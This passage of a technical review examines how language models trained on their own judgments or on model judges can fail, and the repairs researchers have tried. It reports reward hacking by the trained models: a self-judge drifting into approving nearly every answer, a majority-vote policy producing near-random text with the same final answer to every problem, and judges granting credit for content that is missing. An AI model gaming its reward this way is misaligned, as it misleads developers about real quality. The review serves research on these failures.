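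The model's accuracy at following instructions, measured by fixed rules that played no part in the training, fell from 73.9 to 55.1 per cent in 400 steps. Dash and colleagues call this always-yes collapse, in which the judge approves almost every answer to every question. Once good and bad answers receive the same reward, the policy can no longer learn from it.

They give two reasons why sharing parameters makes this likely:

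- **Correlated priors:** the judge starts with the same tendencies as the policy, so it may be most overconfident about the answers the policy writes most easily. It could do well on a test set and still be wrong about the policy's current answers.
- **Gradient coupling:** one update affects both roles, and ordinary training does not favour better answers over a more lenient judge.

When a frozen copy of the starting model judged instead, accuracy was almost unchanged after 200 steps. This suggests that the model's initial judgments were too weak to improve its answers, but the damage came mainly from letting the judge change.

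The researchers could see the fall because they could check these tasks with rules. With letters to Maria, they would have had only the model's own rising score to go by, unless they asked readers.

### Leniency that leaves the ranking intact

An earlier system that deliberately trained its judge also showed leniency. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu et al., 2024) introduced the method, in which one Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters wrote answers, scored them out of five, and compared two of its own written judgments of the same answer to decide which was more accurate. These comparisons supplied the preference pairs for training the judge.

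After two rounds, the judge's average score had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7. Both averages were for answers from the starting model, so the quality of the answers could not have changed. In the notation $S = Q + E$, the whole rise came from $E$, the amount by which the judge overrates answers.

The drift came from the comparisons between judgments. When two judgments gave different scores, the model preferred the one that gave the higher score 63 per cent of the time in the first round and 98 per cent in the second, so by then nearly every such comparison trained the judge to give higher scores.

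Even so, the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 22.9 to 39.4 per cent over four rounds, compared with 35.5 per cent for self-rewarding without the extra judge training. DPO uses only the order of the scores, so adding 0.6 to every score would not change any preference pair. Training suffers when scores cluster near the maximum and the judge can no longer separate good answers from better ones. The researchers named this clustering as a limitation. The judge's agreement with human rankings also improved at first, but the gain did not last into later rounds.

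Meta-Rewarding's results differ from those of Dash and colleagues partly because the two systems used different rewards. In Dash and colleagues' unprotected system, each extra approval increased the reward that training maximised. In Meta-Rewarding, a higher score helped an answer only if it changed the answer's rank.

### Collapse to a single answer

Some self-training methods have no separate judging step. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) tests one such method on mathematics. The model answers each problem 32 times, and each answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise.

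At first this worked almost as well as training on correct answers. On two sets of problems, both methods reached about the same peak accuracy on new problems, roughly double the starting model's. On a larger, harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy with this method peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. Training on correct answers with the same algorithm kept improving accuracy, so the algorithm alone does not explain the collapse.

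The model's reward jumped as its accuracy fell, because the model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every problem. This strategy earns the highest possible reward, since if a model answers "7" to every question, its answers always match. The majority vote was useful early on because correct answers tended to be the most common ones, but the reward never depended on correctness.

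### Repairs that use labelled examples

Dash and colleagues prevented the collapse in shorter runs by giving the judge its own training and opposing leniency directly. Their full method, Soft-SVeRL, maximises

$$\mathcal{J} = \mathcal{J}_{\text{gen}} + \lambda_v\,\mathcal{J}_{\text{ver}} - \lambda_p\,\mathcal{J}_{\text{part}}.$$

- $\mathcal{J}_{\text{gen}}$ is the reward for the answers. For each checklist question, the judge votes several times.
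- $\mathcal{J}_{\text{ver}}$ is the judge's accuracy on examples with known labels. Some come from a fixed collection of labelled data. Others are replay examples, which are the policy's recent answers with labels from the judge's own votes. The researchers left out replay examples on which the votes were too evenly split.
- $\mathcal{J}_{\text{part}}$ measures how often the judge approves items in answers that failed the checklist as a whole. Subtracting it discourages automatic approval.
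- $\lambda_v$ and $\lambda_p$ set the strength of the last two terms.

After 100 steps, the results were:

| Version | Accuracy by the fixed rules |
|---|---|
| Before training | 73.9% |
| Labelled examples, three votes, penalty strength 0.5 | 74.8% |
| The same with penalty strength 0.1 | 75.6% |
| Replay added, three votes | 76.3% |
| Replay added, eight votes | 77.0% |

The best version gained about three points, far less than Dash and colleagues achieved with larger separate judges. The last three versions differ by less than a point from one to the next, or only a few prompts on a test of 541. A strong penalty probably hurt because it also discouraged some correct approvals.

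The repaired runs lasted 100 steps, while the collapse took place over 400, so the repairs may only have delayed it. The known labels are also outside evidence, so the method shows how some outside evidence can stabilize a self-judging model, but not that such a model can stay accurate without any. To use the method for condolence letters, a developer would need letters with trustworthy labels.

Shafayat and colleagues also used a few correct answers, but only to decide when to stop training. They set aside 1 per cent of the hard problems, about 174, and measured the model's accuracy on them as it trained. This accuracy peaked at about the same time as accuracy on other tests, so stopping at that peak kept most of the gain.

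### Repairs that compare a model with itself

When no labels are available, a developer can check whether two versions of the judge agree. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, did this with models of about 7 billion parameters. Such small models were poor at grading in words, so the researchers scored each answer by how much more probable it had become since the start of self-training:

$$r(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x).$$

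Here $\pi_0$ is the initial model. This score uses the policy's own probabilities as the judge, so if training mistakenly raises an answer's probability in early rounds, that answer will score well in later ones.

CREAM ranks the answers with both the current model and the one from the previous round. It then calculates Kendall's $\tau$, which is the number of pairs on which the rankings agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. Suppose the current model ranks the letters to Maria B, C, A, D, and the previous model ranks them A, B, C, D. They agree on four of the six pairs, so $\tau = (4-2)/6 = 1/3$. The consistency rate is

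$$C = \frac{\tau + 1}{2} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

CREAM averages this rate over all prompts and trains on

$$C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{pair}) + (1-C)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{reversed pair}).$$

This has the same effect as training on verdicts where a fraction $C$ favour the chosen answer. If $C$ is one half, the rankings agree no more than unrelated rankings would, and the model learns no preference. If $C$ is 1, the training is ordinary DPO.

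The researchers tested the models on school science questions with known answers:

| Training | Llama 2, round 1 | Llama 2, round 2 | Llama 3, round 1 | Llama 3, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-rewarding | 58.7% | 46.6% | 87.8% | 87.2% |
| CREAM | 59.0% | 62.1% | 88.9% | 89.5% |
| Outside judge | 70.2% | 71.7% | 89.6% | 89.3% |

Before self-training, Llama 2 scored 60.4 per cent and Llama 3 scored 86.8. CREAM prevented most of the damage to Llama 2, the weaker model, but an outside judge that also had the correct labels for these tasks helped Llama 2 much more.

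With Llama 3, the consistency rate rose from 0.73 in one round to 0.92 in the next, but the judge's accuracy in ranking pairs never exceeded 70 per cent. At a rate of 0.92, the training treats the labels as much more reliable than they are. Both judges come from the same network, so a shared error can make them agree.

Different ways of reading the same model can also disagree. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, compared a model's written scores with the ranking implied by its probabilities. On newly generated pairs, the two disagreed 50 to 52 per cent of the time in each of three rounds. If two judges have accuracies $p$ and $q$ and make independent errors, their rate of agreement minus their rate of disagreement is

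$$(2p-1)(2q-1).$$

This is zero only if at least one of the two judges is right half the time, so one of them may have been guessing. Zhou and colleagues trained the judges to agree and used only the pairs on which they agreed. This gave better results than plain self-rewarding.

### Repairs that use the starting model

The temporal self-rewarding method of Wang and colleagues takes losing answers from the initial model so that they stay distinct from the winning ones. It also uses a temporary, further-trained copy of the policy to find better winning answers. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 developed as follows:

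| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-rewarding | 11.0% | 15.7% | 17.1% | 19.7% |
| Losing answers from the initial model | 11.6% | 19.7% | 27.2% | 29.1% |
| Both changes | 19.1% | 29.4% | not run | not run |

Each round with both changes requires training two models, so the two rounds took about as much computation as four of the others. Plain self-rewarding kept improving even as the gap between winning and losing answers shrank, so the weaker signal slowed training but did not stop it.

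Answers from the initial model make the comparisons easier, but they do not correct the judge's errors. If the policy has started to open every letter with a quotation, the winning letter will have one and the initial model's losing letter probably will not, so training on that pair strengthens the habit. The win rates come from GPT-4o's judgments, so a fault that GPT-4o also overlooks may not show up in them.

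Shafayat and colleagues collected the starting model's majority answer to each problem before training began and used those answers as fixed labels throughout. Training remained stable and reached about the same accuracy as when the labels came from new votes during training.

This seems to conflict with the earlier experiment on research proposals, in which a fixed feedback model became less accurate than an updated one. However, a permanent label in mathematics is a specific number, and the policy can earn the reward only by giving it. A fixed judge of open-ended work has to score answers that nobody had written when its training ended, so the policy can still find answers that the judge overrates. The feedback model in the proposal experiment was also updated with the results of real trials. Updating a judge can therefore help when it adds outside evidence, but updating it on its own verdicts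 caused the collapses in mathematics and instruction following.

Choosing easier problems also helped. When Shafayat and colleagues trained only on the third of the problems with the clearest majorities, the model did not collapse in three passes through the data. Selecting problems this way requires no answer key, but a clear majority indicates an easy problem only if the model is usually right when its answers agree. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a newer safeguard, TTRL-Guard, which intervenes when correct answers seem to be disappearing from the vote. It adds that the reward in such methods still depends on the model's own answers.

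### Collapse with a mechanical grader

A policy can also collapse when its feedback comes from a mechanical check. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competitive programming problems. A grader ran each program and gave a reward of 1 if it worked and 0 otherwise. The success rate rose from 25 to 81 per cent in the first 50 steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200.

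That long run used a single random seed, but success also rose and fell in shorter runs with several seeds and two model sizes. Lin's explanation is that training first strengthened useful habits, then narrowed the policy around a few rewarded patterns, so it lost more general programming skills.

Penalties for moving away from a reference model did not prevent this. Over three successive runs of 50 steps, the model finished with success rates of 6, 75 and 22 per cent without a penalty, and 7, 10 and 8 per cent with a strong one. Lin suggests that the penalty tied each new run to the damaged model left by the previous one. Replacing the basic learning algorithm with GRPO improved the final results over a series of runs, but success still fell by about 17 points from the peak to the end of each run. Saving a copy at the right time mattered more. Another 20 steps of training led to a success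 rate of 81 per cent from the copy saved at step 50, but zero from the copy saved at step 150.

A collapse alone therefore does not prove that the feedback was invalid. In Lin's experiment, the reward fell along with the model's performance, so anyone watching the reward would have noticed the problem. In the majority-vote experiment, the reward rose as accuracy fell, which is the pattern of entrenchment. To tell the two problems apart, a developer needs an outside measure of quality or a second run with feedback known to be valid, both of which are easier to get for programs than for letters.

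## Can checklists and checkable tasks stand in for a right answer?

Researchers have tried to give open-ended work some of the properties that, according to verifier's law, make programming easy to train on. They split requests into small requirements, build pairs of answers in which they already know which is better, train judges on mathematics and code, and turn judgments into advice.

### Splitting a request into requirements

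Dash and colleagues also tested a system called Soft-RLVR, which has a separate, fixed judge, unlike the self-judging system that collapsed. In both systems, DeepSeek-R1 writes the checklists before training, and the reward is the share of questions that the judge answers with a yes.

Suppose a user wants a list that has three bullet points, mentions Paris and avoids the word "travel". A response that meets two of these requirements scores 2/3, whereas a judge that passes or fails whole responses should give it zero. Partial credit lets the policy learn from responses that are nearly right. Averaging several verdicts also reduces noise. If the judge makes independent errors on the $K$ questions, the variance of the reward is at most $1/(4K)$. The disadvantage is that partial credit also rewards incomplete responses.

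Dash and colleagues measured the errors of one of their judges, the open model GPT-OSS-20B. When it assessed whole responses, it approved 47.7 per cent of the correct ones and 33.8 per cent of the incorrect ones. When it assessed single requirements, it approved 87.3 per cent of those that the response met and 28.3 per cent of those that it did not. With these rates and independent errors, the example would work out as follows:

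| | One verdict on the whole response | Three-item checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward if the response meets all three requirements | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Average reward if it meets two | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Difference | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Standard deviation of a single reward | 0.47 to 0.50 | 0.19 to 0.22 |

The checklist gives the incomplete response twice as much undeserved credit. But GRPO learns from differences between responses to the same prompt, and the checklist widens that difference and cuts the noise by more than half. Real errors are probably not independent, though. If a judge is lenient about every item in a polished response, averaging will not remove that error.

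A checklist should help less when the judge is already good at assessing whole responses, and the training results fit this. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the trained model followed instructions correctly 84.2 per cent of the time with checklists and 80.8 per cent with single verdicts. With the larger GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 85.0 and 85.6 per cent.

### Better judges and better checklists

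As in the self-judging experiment, accuracy was measured with fixed rules rather than by the judge, and the same model again started at 73.9 per cent. Training directly on those rules for the same 500 steps raised its accuracy to 88.9 per cent, and training with the best learned judge produced about three-quarters of that gain. With the frozen starting model as the judge, accuracy was still 73.8 per cent after 200 steps, even though DeepSeek-R1 had written the checklists.

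To separate the effect of the checklists from that of the judge, Dash and colleagues varied both. After 200 steps, accuracy was:

| Judge | Checklists by the starting model | Checklists by DeepSeek-R1 | True requirements as checklists |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 75.1% | 82.4% | 85.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.0% | 84.0% | 86.6% |

Better checklists helped the weaker judge most. Poor checklists include questions about qualities nobody requested, such as whether the response is engaging, or combine two requirements in one question.

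Soft-RLVR therefore still relied on two outside references, a stronger model to write the checklists and another to apply them. A program could also have checked every requirement in the training prompts. A checklist for Maria's letter could include whether it mentions her father's years on the buses, but deciding whether the letter is consoling would be as hard as the original judgment. Dash and colleagues acknowledge that some subjective tasks may not divide into separate requirements.

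### Credit for missing content

A judge can also misapply a good criterion. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with expert-written criteria. The training reward rose, but the answers met fewer of the criteria according to three stronger models not used in training.

In one case, a patient asked how often to have checkups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule varied by region. One criterion required the model to ask where the patient lived. The answer said only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marked the criterion as satisfied, which Fan and Yoon call vacuous credit.

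To measure how common it was, they took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied it. One training judge, GPT-4o mini, still gave credit to 82.0 per cent of the edited answers, and the newer GPT-5.4 mini to 69.8 per cent. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements instead, the figures were 93.1 and 95.0 per cent respectively. Removing the required content therefore changed surprisingly few verdicts.

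The repair scores each criterion from 0 to 1 on whether the answer satisfies it, contains the required content, and supports that content with evidence, then gives credit equal to the lowest of the three scores. A small model must also be able to answer questions about the key facts by reading only the policy's answer. Combined with revising the criteria during training, these checks raised accuracy on PubMedQA by 6 to 20 points over training with an ordinary judge. PubMedQA's medical questions have known answers, so that result doesn't depend on a judge's taste. The same checks could catch a letter that gets credit for mentioning the father's work without mentioning it, but they couldn't determine whether a mention was tactful.

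### Pairs with a known order

Developers can train a judge without human rankings by constructing pairs of answers in which one is almost certainly worse. Tianlu Wang and colleagues at Meta did this in *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024). Their model rewrites a request into a similar but different one, then answers both. The answer to the altered request serves as the worse answer to the original.

For Maria, the altered request might be for a letter to a colleague whose father has just retired. A good answer would be fluent and warm, but plainly wrong for someone in mourning. The model then judges both letters several times, with written reasoning, and trains on judgments that choose the right one. Several rounds of this raised a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's accuracy from 75.4 to 88.3 per cent on RewardBench, whose labels did not come from the model.

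The researchers built the pairs so that the correct verdict is fixed before the judge sees them, and this construction serves as the outside reference. But such pairs mainly train a judge to detect when an answer does not fit its request. Both letters could open with a quotation, so the comparison would not correct a judge's bias toward quotations. High scores on RewardBench also depend on this kind of skill, and reward models that achieve them can be close to chance when judging writing without obvious mistakes.

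A later Meta method, *J1* (2025), added pairs of right and wrong solutions to mathematics problems and used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts. This makes judging a checkable task, but only for pairs where the developers already know which answer is better.

### From checkable work to subjective work

Moonshot AI relies more heavily on transfer from checkable tasks. According to its 2025 technical report, Kimi K2's critic uses written criteria to compare K2's own answers with one another when the prompt is open-ended. Moonshot first trains the critic on preference data, then keeps updating it during the policy's training with K2's answers to tasks that have verifiable rewards. Moonshot expects the improvement to carry over to the critic's subjective judgments.

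The outside references are therefore the initial preference data, the written criteria and the results of the checkable tasks. Moonshot does not compare the finished model with one trained without these updates to the critic, so its results do not show whether the transfer worked. It also warns that its criteria may favour answers that sound confident, even when a question is ambiguous. Correct verdicts on mathematics would do little to remove that preference.

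Other evidence on transfer is mixed. Dash and colleagues found that training on instruction following, with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, raised accuracy on a mathematics test from 87.6 to 90.2 per cent, although the training included no mathematics. This shows that a skill can spread between tasks, but the result concerns a model's answers, not its judgments, and the transfer ran from softer rewards to mathematics. In Ying and colleagues' tests on stories and poems, a general-purpose model's reasoning ability had almost no relation to its accuracy as a judge. Practice on checkable work may teach a critic to examine arguments carefully without teaching it what mourners want to read.

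### Advice instead of scores

A score shows the policy that an answer was poor but not how to improve it. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Coach*, replace the score with written advice, in a method they call Experiential Learning:

1. The policy answers a prompt.
2. A coach reads the answer and a list of criteria, then writes general advice. After a dull passage for a travel guide, for example, it might recommend concrete sensory details.
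3. A teacher, which is a frozen copy of the starting model, receives the original prompt together with the advice.
4. Training moves the policy, which doesn't see the advice, towards the probabilities that the teacher assigns with the advice in view.

For each answer $y$, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid e, x, y_{<t})\big),$$

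where $e$ is the advice, $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to token $t$, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's probabilities for the next token are from the teacher's. The policy therefore learns something at every token, instead of receiving one number for the whole answer.

Ye and colleagues calculate that a score from 1 to 10 can carry at most 3.3 bits of information, while 1,024 tokens of advice can carry up to 17,600. They note that these are upper limits and do not measure how much useful information the advice contains. When a model advises itself, the advice cannot add any information about what readers want beyond what is already in the model's parameters and criteria.

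In one condition, a frozen copy of the starting policy did all the coaching. Ye and colleagues compared this with reinforcement learning on scores from the same frozen copy:

| Test | Qwen3-8B: before, scores, advice | OLMo-3-7B: before, scores, advice |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts from the training source | 78.1, 79.2, 80.0 | 75.7, 76.0, 77.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 34.5%, 37.3%, 40.0% | 43.6%, 45.9%, 50.8% |
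| Creative writing | 73.8, 74.3, 76.0 | 78.7, 78.8, 78.8 |

Replacing self-coaching with coaching from GPT-4o improved results on the new prompts but lowered the AlpacaEval win rate for both models. GPT-4o had written the criteria for every training prompt, so even the self-coaching model received outside guidance about what to look for. The results therefore support self-generated feedback less strongly than they appear to.

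A smaller experiment suggests that this guidance accounted for much of the improvement. A policy with 1.7 billion parameters scored 64.8 before training and 67.7 after training on scores. It reached 68.1 when the teacher saw only the criteria, with no advice about the policy's answer, and 68.6 when a coach with 4 billion parameters added advice. Training with the criteria alone made the policy worse at following explicit instructions, but training with advice did not.

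*RuACT* (2026) helps explain why stating criteria in a prompt is useful. It identified 100 criteria that none of a model's eight answers had satisfied. In new answers to the same prompts, the model satisfied them 1 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 91 per cent when the prompt stated the criterion, but only to 3 per cent with generic instructions. The model could already meet the criteria but seldom did so without being told, which fits the supporters' view that pretrained models have unused ability.

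GPT-4o graded all the tests of Experiential Learning. It was independent of the self-coach, but it had also written the criteria. If the criteria favoured elaborate writing, the policy would learn to write that way and GPT-4o might then grade it highly. Ye and colleagues say that a stronger model confirmed the main trends, but they give no figures and report no human ratings. They accept that advice does not correct a biased coach.

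Some evidence suggests that training on advice led to less overfitting than training on scores. The policy trained on scores improved more than the policy trained on advice on a sample of the training prompts, but less on new prompts and two other benchmarks. *Learning to Coach for Experiential Learning* (2026) describes a method that instead trains the coach, rewarding it for advice that helps a fixed model answer better.

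### Criteria that change with the policy

A fixed list of criteria becomes less useful as the policy changes. In *RuACT*'s medical training runs, every answer in a group failed a given criterion in 25 per cent of cases, and every answer satisfied it in 36 per cent. GRPO subtracts the group average, so in those cases the criterion had no effect on which answers it favoured. *EvoRubrics* (2026) adds that fixed criteria can be too strict early in training, which may lead a policy to satisfy them superficially.

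Most systems write their criteria before training, using other models or human labels, according to *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026). Several methods from 2026 instead update the criteria or the critic along with the policy. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to write comments that the policy can use. In *EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the policy writes new criteria for itself. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) revises the criteria used to improve an agent's harness, the software around the model that manages its tools, memory and instructions.

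The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* warns that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it relies less on independent evidence. The methods differ in how much of that evidence they keep:

| Method | What changes | Outside reference during training | Final evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RuACT* | Adds finer criteria where every answer passes | Original criteria; Qwen3-32B as judge | A DeepSeek model |
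| Fan and Yoon | Wording and weights of the criteria | Expert-based criteria; separate judge | Known answers on one test, among others |
| Kim and colleagues | The critic | GPT-OSS-120B, which scores the comments | Benchmark judges; readers on 50 prompts |
| Guan and colleagues | Criteria written by the policy | GPT-OSS-120B, which applies the criteria | Claude Sonnet 4.6; annotators on 50 prompts |
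| Chen and colleagues | Criteria for the harness | Whether tasks succeeded | New tasks with their own evaluators |

Kim and colleagues observed that a judge rated larger models' comments more highly, but those comments did not reliably help a given policy revise better. So they rewarded their critic only when a comment identified a real weakness, the policy followed it, and that aspect of the text improved. GPT-OSS-120B checked whether all three had happened. They then used DPO to train the policy to prefer its successful revisions to its first drafts.

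The policy, Qwen3-8B, improved from 72.3 to 76.0 on WritingBench, a test of general writing, and to 76.7 when training alternated between the critic and the policy. A test before the policy's training shows that the content of the comments mattered. Revising without comments raised the score by 1.0 point, revising with comments on a different text by 0.6, and revising with the matching comments by 2.8.

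As a check on the training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, Claude Opus 4.8 rescored 800 revisions and chose the same best revision for 89.5 per cent of prompts. In a blind comparison on WritingBench prompts, three university students preferred the final policy to the one without alternating updates on 36 prompts, preferred the latter on 5, and rated the two as tied on 8. Few other studies of these methods have such clear support from readers. But the judge was about 15 times as large as the critic or the policy, so these results do not show that an 8-billion-parameter model could have judged its own comments well enough.

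### A policy that writes its own criteria

EvoRubric, the method of Guan and colleagues, comes closer to self-judging. For each prompt, training works as follows:

1. The policy writes eight answers.
2. The same policy reads them, along with the existing criteria, and writes four lists of new criteria. Each criterion adds or subtracts points.
3. A frozen copy of the starting policy rejects criteria that it considers false, redundant, impossible to measure or irrelevant.
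4. GPT-OSS-120B applies the remaining criteria to the answers.
5. The policy receives rewards both for answers that score well and for useful lists of criteria.

Training also keeps a fixed set of criteria that the starting model wrote for each prompt, and up to ten of the newer ones. Leaving out penalties for length and number, the reward for a list is

$$R_{\text{list}} = v\,\big(1 + d + \max(\rho, 0)\big).$$

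- $v$ is the share of its criteria that the frozen copy accepts.
- $d$ is the share of the accepted criteria that distinguish between the answers. A criterion that every answer meets, or that none meets, does not count.
- $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores this list gives to the answers and the average scores from the other lists.

Suppose the policy generates a criterion that rewards letters to Maria for opening with a quotation. If only some drafts do so, the criterion distinguishes between them and raises $d$. If the other lists also give higher scores to polished letters, it raises $\rho$ as well. Only the frozen copy could reject the criterion, and that copy may have the same bias. The correlation term rewards agreement between lists from a single model, so it cannot remove an error that all the lists share.

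Guan and colleagues trained separate policies for medicine, writing and science. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the results using each benchmark's own criteria. It belongs to neither of the model families used in training. For Qwen3-8B, the average scores over three training runs included:

| Benchmark | Before training | Fixed criteria | New criteria from an untrained model | EvoRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
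| HealthBench | 34.2 | 38.9 | 39.5 | 45.1 |
| LLMEval-Med (Chinese medical questions) | 49.3 | 53.0 | 51.7 | 53.8 |
| WritingBench | 61.0 | 65.1 | 66.0 | 67.6 |
| Creative Writing | 41.1 | 41.8 | 42.4 | 45.9 |

EvoRubric also did better on both medical tests than a version in which GPT-4.1 wrote the new criteria. The criteria it writes itself can draw on differences between answers that a general checklist misses. For a question about storing insulin, the fixed criteria gave a limit of about 28 days for opened insulin. One answer correctly gave a limit of up to 56 days for a particular type, and the policy then wrote a criterion that rewarded giving separate limits for different types. Knowledge from one answer could therefore improve the others, but a false claim could spread the same way if the frozen copy failed to reject it.

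Three annotators examined the stored criteria for 20 medical prompts after each of four passes through the training data. The share they judged invalid rose throughout:

| 8-billion-parameter policy | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the frozen copy's check | 1.1% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 5.1% |
| Without it | 12.1% | 24.2% | 33.1% | 39.1% |

The frozen copy kept most invalid criteria out, although its verdicts agreed with the annotators' only 78.5 per cent of the time. The rise from 1.1 to 5.1 per cent is small in absolute terms (from 2 criteria to 8), but training lasted only four passes, and nothing suggests the increase had stopped.

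Without the check, the policy's HealthBench score reached 43.1, well above its starting score, even though two in five of its stored criteria were invalid. Its LLMEval-Med score fell to 47.8, below its starting score, so a developer who looked only at HealthBench would have missed the problem.

Human annotators saw less improvement than the benchmark scores suggest. They compared answers to 50 medical prompts without knowing which system had written them. They preferred EvoRubric's answer on 42 per cent of prompts and the answer from the version with an untrained criteria writer on 28 per cent. When the other version used GPT-4.1's criteria, they preferred EvoRubric on 48 per cent and the other version on 38 per cent. With so few prompts, chance could explain both differences. The annotators found EvoRubric's answers more concise and relevant, but more often preferred the other answers for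 completeness. Guan and colleagues did not ask people to compare the writing policy's stories or essays.

*Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) combines changing criteria with an approach similar to training on written advice. The policy sees extra guidance when it acts as the teacher and learns to produce similar answers without that guidance.

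Chen and colleagues use a stronger test of new criteria. Their judge assesses an agent's behaviour without access to the task's outcome. A criterion gains priority if failed attempts often violate it and successful ones rarely do, so one that only sounds sensible eventually drops out. The researchers then adopt a change to the harness only if it improves results on a separate set of tasks. On tasks not used in this process, the average success rate with a Qwen3.5 model rose from 44.2 to 53.7 per cent, compared with 49.2 for the best competing method.

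The same underlying model proposed the criteria, judged the behaviour and revised the harness, but which criteria and revisions were kept depended on the task results. Most of these tasks were in mathematics, programming or information retrieval, where a developer can quickly tell whether an attempt succeeded.

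## Can judgment be trained on outcomes that arrive late?

A developer can run a program and see at once whether it works, but the evidence for many other judgments takes longer to arrive. A model's prediction that a central bank will cut interest rates by June can be checked by July. A strategy memo is easier to assess after six months, when some of its predictions have come true or failed. Some judgments, such as whether a research agenda is sound, may never be settled, and researchers can disagree about them for decades.

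Another reason forecasts suit training is that they rarely affect the events they concern, so one outcome can be used to score every forecast a model might have made. Advice is harder to score because it can change what the user does. If a user takes a job because a model recommended it, nobody finds out how the other job would have gone.

### Practising on the past

Developers can avoid the wait by using past events that the model has not seen. They choose a question whose answer became known only after the model's training data ended, give the model news from before the answer was known, and ask for a probability. Since they already know the answer, they can score the forecast immediately.

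Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025), in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, used this approach to build preference pairs. They took yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as the crowd's probability. For each question, a model wrote two chains of reasoning that ended in different probabilities. The researchers marked the forecast closer to the outcome as better and trained the model on the pairs with DPO. Despite the paper's title, this is not a closed loop, because the preference labels depended on real events.

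*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes training on outcomes from using a model as the judge. An outcome adds information that nobody had when the forecast was made, whereas a judge reassesses the information that the forecaster already had.

### An example with Brier scores

The Brier score measures the error of a forecast $p$ as

$$(p-y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

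Suppose a model is asked whether a dock strike will end within two weeks, and it gives two forecasts, 30 and 10 per cent. The strike lasts longer than that, so the forecasts score 0.09 and 0.01, and the 10 per cent forecast is marked as the preferred one in the pair.

It came closer, but it may not have been the better forecast. Suppose the model practises on many strikes that look alike in the news, and 30 per cent of them end in time:

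| | Strike continues (70% of cases) | Strike ends (30% of cases) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score of the 30% forecast | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Brier score of the 10% forecast | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Winner of the preference pair | 10% forecast | 30% forecast | 10% forecast, in 7 of 10 pairs |

The 30 per cent forecast is correct and has the better average score, yet it loses most of the pairs. It scores better on average because it avoids rare large errors, but DPO ignores the size of errors. A forecast of zero would win just as often as the 10 per cent forecast. With the usual $\beta$ of 0.1, the DPO loss is smallest when the odds of writing 10 per cent instead of 30 have grown by a factor of $(7/3)^{10}$, or about 4,800. Real training stops well short of that, but it moves the odds in the same direction.

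Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger trained two models with 14 billion parameters each. They used 9,800 questions that resolved between July and mid-December 2024, of which 9,427 produced usable pairs, and tested the models on 2,300 later ones. As a control, they trained further copies on the same pairs with the winners chosen at random:

| Average Brier score | Phi-4 | DeepSeek-R1 14B |
|---|---|---|
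| Before training | 0.221 | 0.212 |
| Trained on random winners | 0.214 | 0.212 |
| Trained on real outcomes | 0.200 | 0.197 |

Both trained models roughly matched GPT-4o, a much larger model that scored 0.196. The control shows that most of the improvement came from the outcomes. A third of Phi-4's gain did not come from them, and Turtel and colleagues suspect that Phi-4, which had an earlier knowledge cutoff, learned something from the news articles in the prompts.

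The forecasts also became bolder, as expected from the strike example, and on these questions the boldness helped on balance. DeepSeek-R1 14B came within about 22 percentage points of the outcome on 33 per cent of questions, up from 23 per cent. It missed by more than about 71 points on 8.5 per cent, up slightly from 7.5 per cent.

### Keeping the size of the error

Reinforcement learning can use the Brier score as the reward, so that large errors count for more. But the standard form of GRPO removes much of this extra weight by dividing by the group's standard deviation. For the two strike forecasts, subtracting the group average alone gives the 30 per cent forecast −0.04 when the strike continues and +0.16 when it ends. With a 30 per cent chance that the strike ends, these values average +0.02, so training would favour that forecast. Dividing by the standard deviation turns them into −1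 and +1, which average −0.4, so training favours the 10 per cent forecast, as the ranked pairs did.

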